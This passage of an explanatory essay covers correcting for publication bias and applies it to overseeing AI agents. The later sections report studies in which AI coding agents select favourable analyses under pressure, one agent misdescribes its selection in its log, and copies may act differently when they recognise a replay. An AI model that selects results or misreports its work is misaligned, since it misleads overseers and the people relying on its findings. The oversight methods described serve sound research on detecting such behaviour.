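If readers see only the significant results, the average is 2.49 and there are no nonsignificant results to count ten times. The model can still recover the true effect, because significant results average 2.49 only if the true effect is 1.00. But that estimate depends entirely on the assumption that results below the cutoff also follow the normal curve, which nobody can check.

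The analyst usually has to estimate the weight, here a tenth, as well as the effect. In this example, two figures are enough to estimate both. The shown results average 1.90, and 67% of them are significant. If the true effect were 1.90 and there were no selection, only 48% would be significant. Only the combination of an effect of 1.00 and a relative weight of 0.1 produces both figures.

### Finding the weights without assuming a curve

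Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, prove that two kinds of data can reveal the relative weights even if we don't assume a particular curve for the true effects.

The first kind is replications. Suppose someone repeats every published study with the same sample size and reports the outcome whatever it is. Without selection, the original and the replication are interchangeable, so a significant original with a nonsignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. In the worked example, each pattern has a chance of 0.1685 × 0.8315, or about 1,401 in 10,000. Readers see all 1,401 pairs of the first pattern but only 140 of the second, because only a tenth of nonsignificant originals are published. The ratio of 10 to 1 is the relative weight. Andrews and Kasy extend the argument to replications with different sample sizes.

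The second kind is studies of differing precision. If precise and imprecise studies measure the same range of true effects, the imprecise estimates should look like the precise ones with extra noise. Suppose the true effect is 1 and some studies have a standard error of 0.25. About 98% of them are significant, so selection removes few of them, and an analyst can estimate the effect from the published ones. The analyst can then predict that, without selection, 83% of studies with a standard error of 1 would be nonsignificant. If only 33% of the published ones are, this again implies a weight of 0.1.

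Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 economics experiments that other researchers had replicated. They estimated that nonsignificant results were 2.9% as likely as significant ones to appear, using the replications, and 3.8% as likely using the original studies alone. These figures overstate how selective the journals were, because the replicators had picked the most important significant finding from each paper. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before.

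In 73 psychology studies, results that were not significant at the 10% level were about 1% as likely to be published as results significant at the 5% level. The two methods again gave broadly similar estimates, which is reassuring because they rely on different assumptions.

The third case, 1,000 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, had no replications. Correction reduced the average effect from 0.041 to 0.018. But the estimated weight for significant results in the unpopular direction varied with the assumptions about how true effects are distributed. It was 0.70 with one assumed distribution, 0.23 with a normal distribution and 1.17 with a method that assumed no distribution.

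### Correcting a single result

Once the weights are known, an analyst can correct one study at a time. Andrews and Kasy estimate the true effect as the value at which a shown result would be at least as high as the observed one exactly half the time. Under the rule in the worked example, the corrections are as follows, in standard errors.

| Shown result | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.70 |
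| 2.5 | 1.83 |
| 3.0 | 2.76 |
| 4.0 | 3.98 |

A result just over the cutoff loses most of its size, while a result far above it barely changes.

A judge who already knows how true effects vary doesn't need this correction. Suppose true effects, measured in standard errors, are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If the judge is shown a result of 2.0, the best estimate of that study's true effect is 1.5 whatever the publication rule, because the rule depends only on the result, which the judge can see. The judge needs the selection model earlier, when using a literature with missing results to learn how true effects vary.

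### How far the answer depends on the model

Viechtbauer (2020), in *Selection models for publication bias in meta-analysis*, fitted seven weight functions to 37 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer. The uncorrected log odds ratio was 0.186, or about 20% higher odds of cancer. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.000 to 0.146, or from no effect to 16% higher odds, depending on the weight function.

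One of the two estimates of zero came from a step function. If it is right and passive smoking has no effect, 2.5% of studies should have a one-tailed p-value below 0.025. Seven of the published studies did, so about 280 studies would have to exist, 243 of them hidden. Anyone who finds that number implausible has a reason to prefer a smaller correction. An overseer can run the same check on a developer. A corrected estimate that requires 243 hidden test runs is believable only if the developer had the time and computing power for them.

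The model can also fail outright. According to *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges’ Publication Bias Model* (2019), it sometimes estimates an absurdly large negative average effect, and no valid method can guarantee a confidence set of finite width. This happens because the far tails of very different normal curves look alike. A few results just above the cutoff could come from a modest positive effect, or from a hugely negative average with widely varying true effects and almost all results hidden.

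In simulations from Replication Index's *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses* (2026), only the weight-function model's estimates became biased when the true effects weren't normally distributed.

Two popular alternatives are designed to depend less on a single selection rule. One is *PET-PEESE*, which starts with PET and takes the intercept of Egger's regression as the corrected effect. If that intercept differs significantly from zero, the analyst switches to PEESE, which replaces the standard error in the regression with its square.

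Neither line has quite the right shape. Suppose the true effect is 1, studies are selected by the rule in the worked example, and equal numbers of published studies have standard errors of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Their average estimates are 1.01, 1.32, 1.90 and 2.50. With the usual extra weight on precise studies, PET estimates the effect as 0.77 and PEESE as 1.04. The method uses both because PET does better when there is no effect.

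*Robust Bayesian model averaging* (RoBMA) fits many models, including weight functions and both regressions, and averages their estimates. Models that fit the data well without unnecessary complexity count for more. Averaging protects against relying on one wrong model, but it doesn't help if all the models are wrong in the same way.

### Why p-hacking breaks a model built for withholding

A weight function assumes that somebody hid some results and left the rest unchanged, but p-hacking changes the results themselves. Andrews and Kasy point out that their model still works if a researcher runs two experiments and decides separately whether to report each. It fails if the researcher always reports the more significant of the two, because the chance that one result appears then depends on the other.

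The table shows what happens to a basic weight-function model, with one common effect and one cutoff at 1.96, when the true effect is 1.00 and data are unlimited.

| What researchers do | Average shown result | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hide nine in ten nonsignificant results | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| The same, after nudging every result between 1.5 and 1.96 up to 1.96 | 1.93 | 0.12 |
| Run each study twice and report the higher result | 1.56 | 1.72 |

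Nudging barely changes the average, but it makes the correction badly wrong. It moves results from just below the cutoff onto the cutoff, so the best fit is a tiny effect with nonsignificant results appearing less than 1% as often as significant ones. In the third row, the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Reporting the higher of two results leaves fewer very low results than the model predicts, so the best fit has nonsignificant results appearing *more* often than significant ones.

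Cai and colleagues find that fast p-hacking, such as repeating an experiment until it succeeds, never reduces the bias in published averages. Slow p-hacking, which nudges a result past the significance threshold, increases the bias when journals are only mildly selective and reduces it when they are very selective.

In the worked example, if journals publish only significant results, the published average is 2.49. Nudging adds results at exactly 1.96, the lowest value that can appear, so the average falls to 2.25. If journals publish 80% of nonsignificant results, the same nudging raises modest results, which increases the average from 1.06 to 1.12.

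Cai and colleagues fitted a model of selective publication and p-hacking to two literatures. In 328 studies of nudges (changes to how people encounter a choice), the published effects averaged 0.53 standard deviations. They estimated that the true average was 0.17 and that selective publication alone would have raised the published average to 0.96, so p-hacking had removed about half the bias. In research on whether development aid promotes growth, they estimated that p-hacking had increased the bias by 27%. These estimates depend on the assumptions that true effects are normally distributed and that each study's most significant result was the one that mattered to the journal.

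Every method so far relies on reported standard errors, which p-hacking can also distort. *Spurious Precision in Meta-Analysis of Observational Research* (Irsova and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. A researcher's choices about controls, samples or groupings can shrink a study's reported standard error, and meta-analyses then give that study more weight. If the reported standard error is half the true one, the study gets four times the weight it should.

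AI test results can have the same fault. A developer who asks a model ten questions ten times each may report the results as 100 independent trials. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the true standard error is about three times the reported one.

Irsova and colleagues propose a remedy, *MAIVE*, which predicts each study's precision from its sample size and uses the prediction in place of the reported precision. Sample size is harder to adjust after the fact, but Luskova and colleagues note that researchers who expect a small effect may plan a larger study, which weakens the method.

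### Checks against known answers

Unpublished results are rarely available to researchers, but those of antidepressant trials are, because companies had to register the trials with the US drug regulator. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 trials with the journal articles. The regulator considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as though they were positive, and 3 were published as negative. The published effect was 32% larger on average than the effect in the files.

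With these numbers, even a correct weight gives a wrong answer. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, so the others have a relative weight of 0.4. A reader who knew this and counted each of the 3 negative articles two and a half times would conclude that 14% of trials had failed, when 49% had. The estimate is too low because 11 of the 14 failed trials that journals published appeared as positive articles, and the reader counts those as successes.

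Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Preregistered Multiple-Laboratory Replication Projects*, checked 15 psychology meta-analyses against large replications of the same effects by many laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses reported effects almost three times as large as the replications did, and three correction methods made no substantive difference. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in effects, since a meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment and a replication usually tests one.

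Correction worked better for the 18 economics experiments that Andrews and Kasy analyzed, where the corrected estimates followed the replication results fairly well. In psychology, the corrected estimates followed the replications mainly for studies whose original results were weak.

In a simulation, researchers know the true effects because they set them. Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, simulated literatures with different amounts of publication bias, p-hacking and variation between true effects, and found that no correction method was consistently best. They recommend running several methods and reporting how the conclusion depends on which conditions are plausible. McShane and colleagues likewise advise using selection models more to explore a range of assumptions than to produce one corrected number.

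Luskova and colleagues applied all the methods below to the same 291 estimates of how far school closures set pupils back, and the results show how wide that range can be.

| Method | Estimated loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 |
| PET | 0.271 |
| PEESE | 0.245 |
| Weight function with one cutoff | 0.123 |
| RoBMA | 0.118 |
| MAIVE | 0.119 |
| Right-truncated meta-analysis | 0.039 |

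At their rate of 0.4 standard deviations per school year, the loss is between a tenth and two-thirds of a year. Their two preferred methods, RoBMA and MAIVE, rest on different assumptions but give nearly the same result. But the built-in link between these estimates and their standard errors can distort PET and PEESE.

*Right-truncated meta-analysis*, which gave the lowest figure, is designed to correct for p-hacking. It discards the significant results in the favoured direction, fits a normal curve to the rest and infers the whole curve from that part. Luskova and colleagues discount it because the curve fitted one end of the data poorly. In the nudging example it would give 0.69, which is too low but much closer to 1.00 than the ordinary weight function's 0.12.

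Their choice is reasonable, but an interested party with the same table could pick whichever figure it liked, and a correction chosen after seeing its result is also subject to selection.

### Bounds when nobody knows the rule

Instead of estimating the selection rule, an analyst can ask how bad it would have to be. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Meta-Analyses*, call a result *affirmative* if it is significant in the favoured direction. The *selection ratio*, r, is how many times likelier an affirmative result is to appear than any other. When all the studies are equally precise and share one true effect, the corrected average is

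(sum of affirmative results + r × sum of other results) / (number of affirmative results + r × number of other results)

The analyst can calculate this average for several values of r, or solve for the r that brings it to zero. As r grows without limit, the weight on the affirmative results shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches the average of the non-affirmative results alone. If that average is still on the favourable side of zero, no amount of this kind of selection can account for the whole effect. In the worked example it is 0.70, so the conclusion that the effect is positive holds.

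For the school closures, the 41 non-affirmative estimates averaged a *gain* of 0.021, so extreme selection could reverse the conclusion. Luskova and colleagues found that the ratio would have to be about 30 for the estimated loss to fall to zero, and about 8 for its confidence interval to reach zero. At a ratio of 4, the loss was 0.068 when they allowed for variation between studies.

The selection ratio assumes that the hidden results resemble the published non-affirmative ones. That may be reasonable when a journal rejects null results because they seem dull. But an interested party is more likely to publish slightly unfavourable results and hide very unfavourable ones, in which case even the average of the published non-affirmative results is too favourable.

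The *Copas-Jackson bound* drops that assumption but needs the share of all studies that readers see, p. For studies whose results all have the same standard deviation σ, including real variation between studies, the bias in the average can be at most

σ × φ(z) / p

where z is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. This is how far the average of the top share p lies above the overall average, so the worst selector simply shows the highest results. The limit is 0.20σ if readers see 90% of studies, 0.80σ if they see half and 1.75σ if they see a tenth. In the worked example readers see 25%, so the limit is 1.27, compared with an actual bias of 0.90.

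*Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reprints a classic application of the formula to 14 trials of steroids given to prevent deaths among premature babies. The average log odds ratio was −0.48, or about 38% lower odds of death. When studies differ in precision, the formula replaces σ with the sum of 1/σ divided by the sum of 1/σ², which is 0.39 here. If 14 more trials were hidden, the bias could be at most 0.31, so the treatment would still look beneficial. It would take about 38 hidden trials to bring the average to zero.

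The bound holds only if less precise studies are never more likely to appear than precise ones, and many realistic selection rules break this condition. Hu and colleagues show that the condition can fail when the chance of publication rises with the t-statistic. In their simulations of such rules, the bias exceeded the bound in 49% to 94% of cases. They derive a wider bound, typically one to four times as wide, which the bias exceeded less than 10% of the time when at least 30% of studies were visible. When only 10% were visible, the bias exceeded it in a quarter to a half of cases.

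Both bounds also depend on how much true effects vary, which analysts estimate from the visible studies. McShane and colleagues warn that selection makes studies look more alike than they are, and this would make either bound too narrow.

### Reporting what it would take to reverse a verdict

A judge can use the selection ratio in the same way, and report with its verdict how strong selection would have to be to overturn it. This complements reporting the verdict as a function of pool size, because it suits cases where a developer decides separately whether to disclose each result, rather than choosing a fixed number of results to disclose.

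In the safety-check example, a safe system passes each check with chance 0.9 and an unsafe one with chance 0.6. Suppose a pass is r times as likely to reach the judge as a failure, and the number of results shown carries no information of its own. Each shown pass then has a likelihood ratio of

(0.9 + 0.6/r) / (0.9 + 0.1/r)

This is 1.5 when r is 1 and approaches 1 as r grows.

| Selection ratio r | Probability of safety after 5 passes | Probability of safety after 20 passes |
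|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 88% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 76% | 99% |
| 4 | 65% | 93% |
| 10 | 57% | 74% |
| Only passes appear | 50% | 50% |

If approval requires a probability of 80%, five passes are enough until r exceeds 1.6, and twenty are enough until r reaches 7.6. A judge that reported only "88%" and "99.97%" would make both verdicts look secure, even though mild favouritism could overturn the first.

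For scored tests, the calculation can also give the number of hidden runs to look for. Suppose a developer shows 30 equally precise test results, measured in points above or below the pass mark. Of these, 24 are significantly above the mark and average +6, and the other 6 average −2. The overall average is +4.4. The 24 good results total +144 and the other 6 total −12, so the corrected average falls to the pass mark at a selection ratio of 12. Each of the 6 weak results would then stand for 12 runs, 11 of them hidden, which means at least 66 hidden runs.

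An auditor may be able to rule that out. If the developer's computing records show that it could have done at most 20 unreported runs, the ratio can't have been more than about 4, and the corrected average is still +1.8. That figure assumes that the unreported runs resemble the weak reported ones. Without this assumption, the judge can still say that 20 unreported runs would pull the overall average below the pass mark only if they averaged more than 6.6 points below it.

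## Re-running an AI agent to measure its selection

The corrections described so far either assume a selection rule or infer one from the results shown. If an AI agent selected those results, an overseer can also run the agent again on other data and record what it selects. Every run can start from the same prompt and files with no memory of earlier runs, which isn't possible with a human researcher.

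Suppose a developer's agent decides which safety checks go into a report. An overseer runs copies of the agent on many old sets of results and finds that they include 90% of the passes and 30% of the failures. A pass is three times as likely to be included as a failure, so the overseer can use a measured selection ratio of 3 instead of a guess. In the safety-check example, under the same assumptions as before, five passes with this ratio support a 69% probability of safety instead of 88%.

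Most research on this idea concerns statistics, where an agent receives a dataset and chooses which analysis to report. The evidence pool is then every analysis the agent could have run.

### How much AI analysts select

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents 100 simulated datasets from a trial of an employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured at two follow-up dates. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, the researchers asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and told the agent to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

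| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Significant reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

In data with no effects, an analysis fixed in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data of this kind, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The analyses were therefore sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them.

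The amount of selection depends on the prompt. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran four models 4,946 times on three datasets, with prompts that ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the p-hacking prompt than with the "implausible" prompt, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

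An instruction to select results can also change an agent's conclusions much more than its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the hypothesis was supported. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20 runs, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In 12 of the 20 runs with the instruction to select, Claude Code's plan set no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

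The same instruction had little effect on Codex, whose supporting runs rose from 3 to 5. When the prompt only told the agents that they believed the hypothesis, neither agent's verdicts changed by more than chance could explain.

Whether an agent resists pressure to select results can depend on how the request is worded. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, but searched through many analyses when the request presented this as a way to report uncertainty. Asking an agent to be sceptical can replace one bias with another. In Balani and Panda's own test, a prompt that demanded harsh criticism led a model to cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses.

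### The selection multiplier

For an analysis chosen in advance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there is no effect, so the chance of one at or below u is simply u. For an analysis that an agent chose after looking at the data, the judge needs the chance that the p-value is at most u *given that the agent chose this analysis*. By Bayes' rule, this is

corrected p-value = u × (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is at most u) / (overall chance of choosing it)

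where u is the reported p-value and both chances assume no effect. The fraction is the *selection multiplier*. It does the same job as the weights in a weight-function model, but comes from watching the agent choose.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has two analyses. If the first one has a p-value of p, the agent reports it with probability 1 − p, and otherwise reports the second. For a reported p-value of 0.05, the calculation is:

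1. Over all datasets with no effect, p averages 0.5, so the agent chooses the first analysis half the time.
2. Among datasets where p is at most 0.05, it averages 0.025, so the agent chooses the first analysis 97.5% of the time.
3. The multiplier is 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95.
4. The corrected p-value is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975.

When this agent reports the first analysis, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time. The judge would have to lower the threshold to about 0.025 to bring that rate back to 5%.

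An agent that runs twenty independent analyses and always reports the smallest p-value selects much more strongly. It chooses any particular analysis 5% of the time overall, but 64% of the time when that analysis has a p-value of 0.05 or less. The multiplier is the ratio of these two rates, 12.8, so a reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.64. An agent that fixes its analysis before seeing the data has a multiplier of 1.

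### Estimating the multiplier

*Selective replay* estimates the multiplier in four steps:

1. **Subsample.** The overseer draws many smaller datasets from the original one, using each record at most once per dataset.
2. **Sort.** The overseer runs the agent's original analysis code on each subsample. Subsamples with a p-value at or below the one the agent reported go into a favourable group, and the rest go into an unfavourable group.
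3. **Replay.** A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subsample, starting from the original prompt.
4. **Match.** Each copy states the statistical model it used and the hypothesis it tested. It then reads the original agent's description and says whether the two are the same.

Let a be the share of copies that choose the original analysis in the favourable group, and b the share in the unfavourable group. Then

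corrected p-value = u × a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

The denominator is the overall chance of choosing the analysis, because a share u of datasets would be favourable if there were no effect.

The overseer uses subsamples because the full dataset is the one that led the agent to choose this analysis. Copies that saw nearly all of it would tend to make the same choice for the same reasons. A small subsample contains less of whatever attracted the agent. The theoretical worst-case bound is loose. If the agent chooses an analysis a tenth of the time and the subsamples are a tenth the size of the original dataset, the bound allows an error of 34 percentage points in the chance of choosing that analysis. The method's performance in simulations is therefore more informative than the bound.

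In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The overseer can therefore save money by sorting thousands of subsamples before running any replays.

### Error rates after correction

The researchers tested the method on data with no real effects. One test used a simple program that picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so they could calculate the correct answer exactly. The others used GPT-6-Luna, first on the simulated trials and then on data from three published studies with a randomly assigned treatment that had no effect.

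| Selector and data | Datasets | False positives before correction | False positives after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 400 | 22% expected | 4.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, simulated trials | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna, real data with no treatment effect | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

A result counts as significant in these tests only if the upper limit for its corrected p-value is below 0.05. The limit accounts for the uncertainty from running a finite number of replays.

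In the simulated trials, copies of GPT-6-Luna chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The median multiplier was 19. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no copy chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate and the researchers counted the result as not significant. A missing estimate is more likely when a prompt is so open that the agent rarely makes the same choice twice.

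The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant on 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. For the smaller effect, the analyses GPT-6-Luna chose were significant on new data 67.9% of the time. An overseer who can collect new data may therefore do better by running the agent's chosen analysis on it than by re-running the agent.

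### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to two real questions. For the first, they used a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. The model reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

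Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The multiplier was 1.72 and the corrected p-value was 0.043. The p-value's upper limit was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the stricter test.

GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, had a multiplier of 1.98 on the same task, so it did not select less. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from whether only evidence shapes its conclusions, and a more capable agent can still be swayed by other things.

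Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, and in 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the survey, but disguising the data raised the multiplier only to 1.01. The same model reported significant results on 74% of the simulated trials, so a good result on one task doesn't show that an agent is safe on another.

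The second question was whether people in countries with more immigrants support the welfare state less. GPT-6-Luna received survey data from 46 countries and a request from a fictional pro-immigration group for the "most compelling finding". It ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.012. The multiplier of 2.42 raised the p-value to 0.030, and the upper limit on the corrected value was still below 0.05. Selection had made the evidence look stronger than it was, but some remained after correction.

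In its log, the agent called its comparison of outcomes a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". An overseer who relied on that account would have missed the selection visible in the replays.

An overseer also cannot rely on agents to correct their own p-values. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas selective replay gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, so the size of its correction depended heavily on which run the overseer saw. In the simulated trials, most reports of significant results contained some such correction, but only 7% to 25% of them, depending on the agent, gave the corrected figure in the opening.

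### Comparing a result with the alternatives

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their *m-value* shows how extreme a reported result is among the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data:

m-value = 2 × the smaller of (share of alternatives at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

If a report were a random draw from the alternatives, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.02 means that 1% of the alternatives are at least as extreme as the report in the same direction.

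Researchers seldom record every analysis they try, so Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate alternative analyses, a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the immigration question, they gave each agent one of three personas (for immigration, against it or neutral) and ran each persona 20 times. In each run, the agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and logged them all. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed a check for major errors and became the comparison set.

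The middle 95% of those results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the same data could support a strongly negative conclusion or a clearly positive one.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams that had studied the same question. If the teams' reports had been random draws from the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones. Selective reporting could explain this, but so could differences in method, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

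### Judging a report on its own

The personas came from an earlier part of the study. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, on immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. They also instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and did not ask any agent for a particular result.

On immigration, the gap between the average estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Their results were nearly identical in the first round, then moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose what to report. When two agents got almost the same negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to a possible hidden cause and tried to adjust for it.

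An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three human reviewers checked each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers had doctoral-level training in statistics and saw about as much detail as a published paper gives, but they often disagreed with one another.

AI pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so a pass did not help a reader decide which of two opposing reports to believe. Similarly, in the minimum-wage experiment, AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses sound even though the agent was selecting among them. A judge who checks only whether a report is methodologically sound will miss this kind of selection.

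Access to the full record of an agent's work helps a judge detect selection. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that could read every step of a run. It rejected 57% of runs whose prompt encouraged p-hacking and 23% of runs with a neutral prompt. A neutral run was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence of an honest search. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

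### What the two methods measure

The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same result. Gunsilius and colleagues compared GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding with 811 analyses from 60 runs and calculated an m-value of 0.23, so the finding was unremarkable. Yet selective replay showed that the agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked at least as favourable. The finding was typical because the other agents' analyses also tended to be negative.

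Conversely, an agent that always uses the same unusual analysis, regardless of the data, has a multiplier of 1 but may have a very small m-value.

| | Selective replay | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The agent and its prompt | The dataset |
| What varies | The dataset | The analysis |
| Warning sign | The agent chooses an analysis more often when it looks favourable | Few alternatives give such an extreme result |
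| What it can miss | A bias that is the same on every dataset | Selection that leads to an ordinary-looking result |
| Runs in the immigration studies | 1,000 for one result | 60 for the whole question |

An overseer of AI systems has reason to worry about fixed biases. For example, if a developer's agent always reports the easiest safety benchmark, selective replay will find nothing wrong, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results. Comparing that benchmark with others the agent could have used is more likely to reveal the problem.

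In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, the instruction changed Claude Code's written verdict but hardly changed its estimates. Neither method detects this, but a simple check is to run the agent again with a neutral prompt and compare the verdicts.

### Assumptions and costs

Selective replay depends on each copy describing its analysis truthfully. If copies in the minimum-wage example disguised half of their matches on favourable subsamples, the multiplier would fall from 1.72 to 0.88, and the correction would make the finding look stronger than the agent had reported. For that task the researchers had GPT-6.1-Sol check GPT-6-Luna's claims about matches. An overseer could also run both programs on the same few datasets to see whether they give the same estimates.

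The agent must also select roughly the same way on small datasets as on large ones. If it selects more strongly on the full dataset, the correction will be too small, and more replays won't fix this. The overseer needs the same model, tools and settings as in the original run. The sampled units must be independent of one another, which for agent logs means sampling whole tasks instead of single lines, because a line often depends on the lines before it.

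A more serious gap is that replay measures only selection by the agent, not by the developer. Suppose a developer writes twenty prompts, each specifying a different fixed analysis, and shows the judge only the run with the smallest p-value. Every copy of the agent given that prompt will repeat the same analysis, so the multiplier will be 1. But if the twenty analyses are independent, the right multiplier for a p-value of 0.05 is 12.8. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody revises the prompt after seeing results. An overseer would need a record of every prompt and run to check that assumption.

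The m-value depends on having a representative set of alternative analyses. Miao and colleagues found that rebuilding their set with a different model and agent gave similar m-values, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But whoever builds the set can manipulate it. If a result has an m-value of 0.02 among 4,392 analyses, adding 68 equally extreme analyses on the same side would raise the m-value above 0.05 and cost about one dollar at the study's prices. The overseer should therefore choose the personas and run the agents.

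Personas may also produce less variation in analyses by newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 found significant effects that matched their persona. No agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did.

The m-value is usually cheaper than selective replay. Miao and colleagues spent about $1.68 per run and $100 on the whole immigration question, and the same comparison set can be used for every claim about that question. Selective replay needs separate replays for each reported result. At $1.68 per run, the 240 replays used in some of the simulations would cost about $400, and the 3,000 used in the minimum-wage example would cost about $5,000.

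### When an agent behaves differently in a replay

An agent that recognises a replay might behave better than it did in the original run. The researchers tried to keep copies from recognising the replay by giving each one an identical workspace and no access to other runs. They also changed the sample sizes in the documentation to match each subsample, because copies in early experiments had noticed the mismatch and spent time trying to explain it.

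Another of their experiments shows how much recognition could matter. They told GPT-6-Luna to report a particular analysis if it was significant in the desired direction, and otherwise to report the most favourable alternative. Copies of the model chose that analysis on 198 of 200 favourable subsamples but only 9 of 200 unfavourable ones. The correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.37, close to the exact answer of 0.35.

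Some copies might realise that they were in a replay and report the named analysis whatever it showed. If a tenth of them did so, the corrected p-value would be about 0.16. If half did, it would be 0.048, which would count as significant. This works only if the copies know which analysis to repeat. If they instead switched to unrelated analyses equally often in both groups, matches would become rarer but the multiplier would stay about the same.

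An overseer can test whether an agent behaves differently in replays by putting realistic datasets with no effects into its ordinary work and comparing its choices in the two settings. If the agent reports significant results on 98% of those datasets in ordinary work but on only 10% of similar ones in replays, the overseer shouldn't use the replays to correct the agent's p-values.

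## Setting rules for how evidence is collected and shown

Replay measures an agent's selection after it has happened. An overseer with authority over the developer can also limit selection before the judge sees any evidence. There are four main ways to do this, from strongest to weakest: the judge draws a random sample itself, the developer registers the evidence pool in advance, the developer logs every run, or the developer reports how many items it tried.

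### Letting the judge draw the sample

If the judge draws items from the pool at random, a judge trained on random evidence needs no correction. Even a small sample can reveal that a developer is hiding many unfavourable results. Suppose 30% of the developer's results are unfavourable and the developer shows none of them. Each random draw has a 0.7 chance of missing the unfavourable results, so the chance that n draws all miss them is 0.7ⁿ, or about 2.8% for ten draws.

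| Share of the pool that is unfavourable | Chance that ten draws all miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

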